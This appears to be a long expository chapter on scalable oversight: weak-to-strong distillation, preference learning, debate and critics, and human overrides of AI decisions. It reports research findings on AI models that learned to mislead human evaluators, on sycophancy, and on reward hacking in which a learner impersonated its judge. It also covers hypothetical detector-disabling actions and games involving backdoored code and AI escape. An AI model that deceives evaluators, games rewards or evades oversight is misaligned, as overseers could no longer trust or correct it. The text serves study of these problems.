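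### What Direct-OPD saves, and where it fails

Training a weaker model and transferring the change to a stronger one can take less compute than training the stronger model directly. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 A100 processors took about 160 hours for the 1.5B model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. Transferring the small model's change to the 7B model took about 4 more hours on 8 processors. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the 7B model performed better after this transfer than after its own reinforcement learning. Transferring the small model's change after only 300 steps was less effective than transferring its change from later in training.

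The equation holds exactly only if the small model has reached the optimum of the penalised objective. Otherwise the difference rewards whatever training changed, including side effects. The difference is also unreliable in text that neither version of the small model would have written, because both may give a token a tiny probability, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be large without meaning anything.

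Feng and colleagues saw signs of this in longer answers. After 40 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% over the two competitions when training covered the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, and 45.6% when it covered 6,000. Training on the longer answers had moved the model further in the small model's direction, yet its accuracy was lower. Higher reward also did not reliably indicate higher accuracy.

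The penalty for moving the learner away from its starting point must therefore be strong enough to keep the learner where the signal is meaningful, but weak enough to let it learn. The best strength differed between pairs of models. Direct-OPD adjusts the strength automatically, raising it when the average signal is positive and lowering it when the average is negative.

### Other differences that can teach

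In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a similar difference to build an artificial overseer. They start with the learner's original token scores, add the scores of one small model and subtract those of another. The learner then trains on its own outputs to match the resulting probabilities. If the two small models are the same model before and after reinforcement learning, this is close to Direct-OPD's theoretical target. They also try two differences that involve no reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores for the learner, Qwen3-8B, on four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

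| Source of the difference | Mathematics, before and after | Programming, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | 17.0%, then 51.8% | 57.6%, then 60.9% |
| 4B model and 0.6B model | 17.0%, then 23.0% | 57.6%, then 58.8% |
| 4B model with a correct hint and with a wrong one | 17.0%, then 18.4% | 57.6%, then 58.7% |

The large gain in the first row came from an overseer that was smaller than the learner but more capable. After reinforcement learning, the 4B overseer scored 48.8% in mathematics, compared with 17.0% for the 8B learner. Plain imitation of the overseer already raised the learner to 46.5%, so the difference method accounts for the remaining 5.3 points, which took the learner past its overseer. In programming, the learner stayed slightly below the overseer's 61.5%.

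In the other two rows, every source was worse than the learner, and the gains were much smaller. The information came from what a larger model gains in pre-training, isolated by subtracting the 0.6B model from the 4B one, and from hints that contain a privileged reference solution.

### Rescaling the learner's own training

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, OPRD, that relies even less on the small model. The learner does its own reinforcement learning with a program that checks its answers, and the small model only affects the size of the learner's training updates in one direction.

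At each token, the checked reward gives a gradient g, a list of numbers for how much to raise or lower the score of each possible next token. The change in the small model gives a direction d of length one. OPRD replaces the gradient by

g + λ × (d · g) × d

The product d · g measures how much of the gradient lies along d. With the default λ of 0.5, that part becomes 50% larger and the rest stays the same. If g is (2, 1) and d is (1, 0), the new gradient is (3, 1). If g is (−2, 1), the checked reward conflicts with the small model, and the new gradient is (−3, 1). The small model therefore cannot reverse an update, and OPRD also strengthens the learner's departures from it. Because these departures are less reliable early in training, OPRD introduces the strengthening gradually.

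Park and colleagues compared the methods with a 4B overseer and an 8B learner on AIME 2024, logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and a text-manipulation task. Each trained learner's score is an average over five checkpoints, so it reflects the speed of learning as well as the final level.

| | AIME 2024 | Logic puzzles | Text manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
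| Learner before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 | 45.4 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 45.7 |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| OPRD | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 | 60.8 |

OPRD has an advantage over the methods in the three rows above it because its learner is also trained on whether its own answers are correct. The comparison with reinforcement learning alone is fairer, since both use the same checked reward, and OPRD leads by 15 points. The low score for Direct-OPD is weak evidence about the case it was designed for, because here the overseer started far ahead of the learner, so the learner could gain a lot from ordinary imitation. Park and colleagues also took the settings for both rival methods from the original papers, and both methods are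 sensitive to those settings.

The overseer's own score did not limit the learner. On the logic puzzles, an early version of the 4B model that solved 29% of them helped the 8B learner reach about 88%. Later versions of the 4B model generally led to faster learning.

OPRD fails when the learner almost never succeeds, and such a learner needs an overseer that can show it what to do. If every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, the gradient is zero, so OPRD has nothing to enlarge. A 1.7B learner that mostly wrote invalid answers to the logic puzzles stayed below 20% with OPRD but reached 40.5% with ordinary on-policy distillation from an 8B overseer.

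In another failure, the small model's change included more than better reasoning. On the Color Cube puzzle, reinforcement learning had also made the small model's answers much shorter. OPRD passed on the preference for short answers, and the learner stopped improving at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues instead measured the change from step 30 of the small model's training, after most of the shortening had happened, the learner reached 89.5%. Somebody had to notice the side effect and choose a better starting point, and here the checked reward made it easy to see that something was wrong.

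### Whether the learner keeps its other abilities

A learner that improves at mathematics may get worse at other tasks, particularly if it absorbs a smaller model's habits. Yu and colleagues tested this after mathematics training with the 4B model that had been through reinforcement learning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the learner rose from 38.9% to 56.5% with their method. Ordinary distillation reached 54.4%, so most of that gain did not depend on the method. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the learner went from 26.3% to 27.0% with their method and to 25.9% with ordinary distillation. The IFBench changes are too small to show much, but neither benchmark showed signs of serious damage.

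There is less evidence for the other two methods. Yu and colleagues note that Direct-OPD was tested only on mathematics. Park and colleagues compared writing style using 101 features, such as grammar and punctuation. The OPRD learner wrote more like a learner trained by reinforcement learning alone than like its overseer, while ordinary distillation made the learner write more like the overseer. A learner can keep its style and still lose knowledge or skills that the mathematics problems don't test.

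## Judging work the overseer could not produce

Several methods in the previous section relied on a program to check the learner's answers. No such program exists for most tasks, but a person may still recognise good work. Training from comparisons turns this recognition into a reward, so the overseer doesn't have to demonstrate the task.

### Choosing between two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to do backflips. A backflip is hard to demonstrate by steering the robot's joints, and it is unclear what formula would reward one. Anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, though. The method runs three processes side by side:

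1. The learner acts, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise a reward predicted by a neural network, the reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains to predict all the person's choices so far.

The reward model gives each step a number. If the numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

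exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted reward totals for the two clips are R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 71%. If the person picks the second clip, training reduces R₁ relative to R₂.

The robot learned from 900 comparisons to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The researchers made the comparisons themselves in less than an hour. A backflip has no official score, so they could assess the result only by watching it. On simulated robot tasks that do have a score, learning from 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Contractors with one or two sentences of instructions made most of those comparisons. In both cases the learner got its goal from human choices and acquired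 the skill by trial and error.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) extended this to a harder movement, with a Hopper that learned from 300 comparisons to flip twice in each jump. A single moment doesn't show how many rotations came before it, so the reward model had to use the preceding steps. A learner failed when its reward model scored each step separately.

The overseer has to keep making comparisons as the learner changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had no comparisons from the states that the learner later reached, much as a behaviour-cloning dataset has no labels for such states.

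A clip can also leave out information the overseer needs. In the game Qbert, the learner trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the robot tasks, the standard reward penalizes using too much force at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching the clips can't see force, and so couldn't tell whether a robot was straining its motors.

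### When checking is easier than producing

Solutions to some problems are far easier to check than to find. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, use the example of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but anyone given a combination can check it against the conditions one by one. The same is true of formal proofs and of robot tasks with a visible result, such as fitting a peg into a hole.

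*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two ways a check can go wrong. The check itself may pass a false claim, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. Suppose a program sorts every list correctly unless a number appears twice. A careful person whose test lists contain no repeated numbers will approve it.

As with takeovers, checking loses much of its advantage when flaws are hidden or consequences are delayed. Someone approving a flood defence has to predict how it will perform, which takes much of the knowledge needed to design it. And if a learner recommends a treatment because of a pattern in a million patient records, a doctor who doesn't know the pattern can't tell whether the recommendation is good. Lechner and colleagues suspect that cases like this will be common, because an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in raw computation than in having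 learned facts that people haven't.

Even with a good check, the learner may not learn the task. If it never finds a combination that satisfies the conditions, the overseer rejects every attempt, which gives the learner little idea where to look.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause a learner to make many extra mistakes. When a learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels eventually lead to roughly k extra mistakes. In their model of debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdict on an argument. They construct tasks in which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10, a judge who errs in 1% of rounds could cause mistakes in about 10% of them, ignoring a constant factor. These are worst cases, and the effect may be smaller on ordinary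 tasks.

### Models that learned to mislead their evaluators

A learner trained on approval can gain more of it by doing better work or by making bad work harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happened. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the backflip method to language models.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The reward for reading came from a model of human judgements, either of answers like these or of chatbot responses in general. There were too few human judgements of programs, so the programming task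 rewarded passing the two simplest tests. The results of those tests agreed with the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |
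| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop for the middle column, where approval rose 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. But these programs were convoluted and hard to read, so the evaluators relied on their tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

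Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of approval. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the imperfect reward probably caused the misleading behavior. The experiment used small models, and the evaluators had little time and could only mark answers right or wrong. More time or more detailed feedback might have made them harder to mislead.

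A more familiar form of the same problem, described in later work, is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, which the model called "incredibly powerful". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in preference data becomes a bias in the reward and then in the model's behaviour. An outside reader can easily recognise this kind of flattery, whereas Wen and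 colleagues' evaluators missed errors even when looking for them.

### Christiano's argument for a better-informed overseer

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, argues that an overseer needs to know what the learner knows. The problem of ensuring this is called informed oversight. One of his examples is an AI that protects a computer network from attack. His argument has five steps:

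1. Training rewards the learner when the overseer concludes that things went well, here that nobody attacked the network.
2. Training also gives the learner knowledge about the world, because knowledge helps it earn reward. The overseer doesn't automatically gain the same knowledge.
3. The learner may therefore find an action that looks good to the overseer but that the learner itself could recognise as harmful. Disabling the system that detects attacks earns as much reward as stopping them.
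4. Letting the overseer observe everything the learner observes isn't enough. Network traffic is a stream of bits, and someone who can't interpret it may watch an attack without noticing.
5. A trustworthy reward therefore needs an overseer that knows every particular thing the learner knows. Being more capable in general is not enough.

The results of Wen and colleagues support part of step 3, since training produced work that looked right but was wrong. They don't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. A method that reads a model's internal activations had detected deliberately inserted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly, but it did hardly better than chance at detecting the errors in this study.

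Christiano proposes to keep the overseer ahead of the learner through amplification, in which the overseer, a person or a program, makes many calls to the current learner and combines the results. *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents the method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that the training signal for a hard question comes from combining answers to easier subquestions. The learner trains on that signal, and the overseer then uses the improved learner to answer harder questions. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, using search instead of subquestions, but it was also corrected by the rules of Go and the result of each game.

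Suppose an overseer has to judge a contract of 40 clauses with help from the current learner, which can reliably examine only a few clauses at a time. Checking each clause separately takes 40 calls to the learner. If a trap depends on two clauses, checking every pair takes 780 calls, and checking every group of three takes 9,880. The overseer may know which combinations matter and so need far fewer calls. But if the learner misunderstands a legal term, it may repeat the mistake in every call, and more calls won't correct it.

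Amplification doesn't automatically solve informed oversight, which Christiano considers a problem that must be solved for amplification to work well. Training adjusts the learner's parameters on a huge amount of data, and he finds it far from obvious how to guarantee that an overseer's explicit procedure will capture everything the learner picked up.

### Can such an overseer compete?

One objection is that an overseer made of many calls to the learner uses too much compute, so developers whose reward takes less compute could train faster. Christiano replies that the overseer can save compute by judging only a sample of the learner's actions. If judging an action takes ten times as much compute as producing it, judging every action brings the total to 11 times what the learner uses alone, while judging one in ten brings it to twice. He adds that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss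 compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

The backflip method already works with a small sample. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions, and the reward model predicted the feedback for the rest. But the Pong example shows that a reward model can predict feedback badly. Christiano's reply leaves open how well a learner would do with so few verdicts when each takes a lot of effort to produce.

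A second objection is that the overseer may not need to know so much, because it could give low approval to any action it doesn't understand. Christiano accepts that this might be safer but thinks it would give up too much, since some beneficial actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. By the time amplification lets the overseer understand those actions, the learner may have found more sophisticated ones. He also doubts that actions divide neatly into those the overseer understands and those it doesn't, since almost any action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

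The overseer could instead approve actions that have worked in the past. Christiano thinks this brings back the original problem, because the learner may know that an action only appeared to work. For example, when an attack detector raises no alarms, the overseer can't tell from that whether the network is safe or the detector is broken.

Christiano sees two problems with relying on the learner to explain its reasons. The overseer may need help to see why an action is bad, and a learner that wants approval has no reason to offer that help. Some of the learner's knowledge may also consist of complicated patterns in its training data that no short explanation can convey.

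Critics point out that people accept similar risks in their own decisions, because they often do what has worked before without knowing why. Christiano replies that someone who works out a sophisticated plan usually understands why it should work, unless they found it by luck or by a very powerful search. But he concedes that relying on past success is too useful to give up, and that it can reintroduce the same risks.

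### Adding a critic

If the overseer needs help to see why an answer is bad, a second model can look for flaws in the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their work was also harder to criticise, so scaling up both models doesn't necessarily make the overseer's job easier.

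Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, the same model in another role, said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer's defence of its own solution. The last column of the table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

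| Task | Proposer and critic (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in judging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

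The two small changes could easily be due to chance, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The size of the critic's advantage in solving problems doesn't explain the pattern, since in programming the pair with the largest gap gained nothing and the pair with the smallest gap gained the most.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped if it could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could, and if the judge checked the critique. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge did much less of its own checking after receiving a critique. Developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

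Where the critic helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. The reduction is especially useful in training, where every false approval rewards faulty work. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

### Debate before human and machine judges

In the debate method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone could recognise it once the opposing model pointed it out.

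The early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge could not see, and that the advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage too. Part of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence, which is easier than helping the judge understand evidence it already has. Consultancy was also easy to beat in experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

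In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Neither side had a hidden text, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges and weaker AI judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate, so each group's first answers measure its accuracy without help.

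| Judge | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The human judges' accuracy improved by 16 points, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only moderately above it. The experiments were small, with 507 human judgements across five of them. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related topic after the debate, to see whether they had learned something more general. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but their own statistical test does not support that.

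Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Neither voting nor discussion significantly improved accuracy in groups of language models. In groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to a wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The reverse was true in more diverse groups.

Debate sometimes made individual language models more accurate and sometimes less. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were already right about 85% of the time, so they had many correct answers that debate could lead them to abandon. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy could be due to chance.

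### Training against a critic

A judge of debates, like a reward model, may fail once a learner trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human judge.

The learner was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model that solved mathematics problems, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. In the debate version, the same learner also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The experiment used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

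| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The judge solved only 66.7% of these problems, so the learner surpassed it even without a critic. The learner's additional ability probably came from its own pre-training and practice, and the judge's verdicts, averaged over eight votes, favoured correct solutions often enough to bring it out.

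The two-point difference matters less than what happened later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The learner had begun to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is valuable because, as with weak labels, developers can't tell when to stop training without correct answers.

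The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words, although this can leave too little room to explain a subtle error. They expect players trained with debate to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also discuss an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

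The learner exploited the judge faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, as in the backflip experiment, than when it saw one solution at a time. This happened because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge needed more help. They prevented the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to 50 words. This judge did better when the solver could also reply to the critic, and the learner's accuracy then nearly matched that of debate with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, but no learner was being trained against their judges.

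Mathematics is a favourable case because every problem has a definite answer. But the experiment made checking harder by requiring the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, since a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. A judge that found a flaw might therefore have to solve the problem itself.

When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on correct answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. This limited how much the critic's accuracy could help the judge.

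### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseer falls further behind. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. Each model received one rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating is E_H and the overseer's is E_G, the overseer wins with probability

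1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The overseer's chance of success is 50% when the two ratings are equal and 9% when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. The last column gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the strongest opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

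| Game | What the overseer must do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which debater is right | overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a hidden opponent in a group | overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | find a flaw hidden in a program | opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep a simulated AI from escaping | overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than the others, but it is almost no better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. In the backdoor game, stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models.

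The percentages are calculated from fitted lines and assume a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps make each success more likely, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game, in either role. If overseer and opponent are evenly matched at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points both succeed with probability 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps both succeed with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. Adding intermediate overseers helps only if the task favours the overseer at equal ability.

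The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model can be trusted once oversight has succeeded. But an undetected flaw in one overseer could affect every later step. The opponents in the experiments were also following instructions to deceive, and models that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. The measure of general ability is weak too, because it depends on which responses people prefer. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from the same website, and the learner trained with that reward model became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

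## People overriding deployed systems

When a person overrides a learned system already in use, the override changes one decision and may never be used to train the system. If a loan officer rejects a program's recommendation, the applicant gets a different answer, but the program would still make the same recommendation for the next similar applicant. In such cases, the overseer's contribution is the number of decisions they improve minus the number they make worse.

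### Overriding a system that is usually right

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. Its overseer is right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. On average, 100 cases divide up like this:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

The overseer and the system disagree in 26 cases, and the overseer is right in only 8 of them. The result depends on which of the 26 the overseer overrides.

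| What the overseer overrides | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Every disagreement | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Half of the disagreements, at random | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| Half of the cases where it is right, a tenth of those where it is wrong | 4 | 1.8 | 92.2 |
| Only the cases where it is right | 8 | 0 | 98 |

An overseer that overrides the system whenever they disagree has in effect replaced it. An overseer less accurate than the system helps only if it chooses well which disagreements to act on. In this example, it must be more than 2.25 times as likely to override the system when it is right as when it is wrong, because there are 18 possible bad overrides for every 8 good ones. It therefore needs some sign of when its judgement is reliable, such as a fact that the system did not have.

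Choosing which decisions to override becomes harder as the system improves. If the system is right 99% of the time, only 0.8 good overrides are available per 100 cases, against 19.8 bad ones. An overseer with the same habits as in the fourth row now gains 0.4 and loses 1.98, which lowers the total to 97.4. Those habits added 2.2 points before the system improved and now subtract 1.6. To break even, the overseer would have to be about 25 times as likely to override when right as when wrong.

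The example also assumes that the overseer's mistakes are independent of the system's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated, because both can rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. If the overseer shares half of the first system's ten errors, only 5 good overrides are possible, against 15 bad ones, and the same override habits produce 91 instead of 92.2. An overseer that shares all ten errors cannot improve on the system, however carefully it chooses when to override.

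### What happened when people had the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, much as in the example.

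The table gives their results as Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
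| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

On average, people performed better with the AI than without it, but the people or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, performed better still. The figure for creative tasks is based on 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

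When the AI alone outperformed people alone, people working with the AI still beat unaided people by 0.74. Participants evidently followed the AI often enough to benefit from it, but too rarely to match its performance.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, though the design was the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

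The two results are consistent with this. Overriding disagreements at random gives a score between the two parties' own scores. The hotel result of 69% is what people would have got by overriding 22% of disagreements at random, so it is no evidence that they chose well which ones to override. The bird result is higher than both parties' own scores, which random overriding cannot produce.

But part of the split would appear even if everyone were equally good at choosing when to override. If an overseer is right 95% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time, then in 100 cases there are 9.5 good overrides available and 4.5 bad ones. The overseer could override every disagreement and still raise accuracy by 5 percentage points. A more accurate overseer therefore needs less skill at choosing when to override, though it may also have more.

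Two popular remedies, having the AI give an explanation and having it report its confidence, made no significant difference to performance across the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues think it may work better to give the person and the AI the parts of a task each does best. Only three of the experiments fixed such a division in advance, and their four results average +0.22, with a margin of error far too wide to show whether it works better.

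Later evidence mostly agrees. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same group, finds an advantage of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. The earlier experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so the pattern seems to have persisted since generative models arrived. The loss is larger than in 2024, as one would expect if the AI is now more often the stronger of the two, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023.

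*AutoAnalysis* compares 1,955 results with people alone, which shows whether the AI helped the person. Only 171 of those results also come with a measurement of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten cannot show whether the person helped the AI.

*Confirmation bias* cites 2021 experiments by Liu and colleagues in which human–AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The experiments used examples unlike the AI's training data, where a learned system is least reliable and people might be expected to help most.

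Laboratory participants usually see the same material as the AI, whereas a real overseer may know more. For example, a loan officer who has phoned the applicant's employer has an independent source of information, and can follow a simple rule of overriding the AI when the call revealed something that was not in the file. The experiments provide little evidence about overseers who have such information.

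Good and bad overrides are also hard to count in everyday use, because an organisation carries out only one of the two decisions. If a loan officer rejects an applicant whom the program recommended, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. A lender can partly solve this problem by granting a small random sample of the disputed loans and recording what happens, though it will lose money on some of them.

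### When there is too little time to check

An overseer with excellent judgement can still fail for lack of time. In the example, the gain of 2.2 answers per 100 assumes that the overseer examines all 100 cases. Suppose the system's output triples but the overseer's hours stay the same. If the overseer examines a random third of the cases with the same care, the gain falls to about 0.7 per 100. If it skims all of them instead, it might catch only 30% of the good overrides and make 15% of the bad ones. It would then gain 2.4 answers per 100 and lose 2.7, so the system would do better without an overseer.

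*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through such an increase. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of new requests.

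The company reached its target after ten months. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

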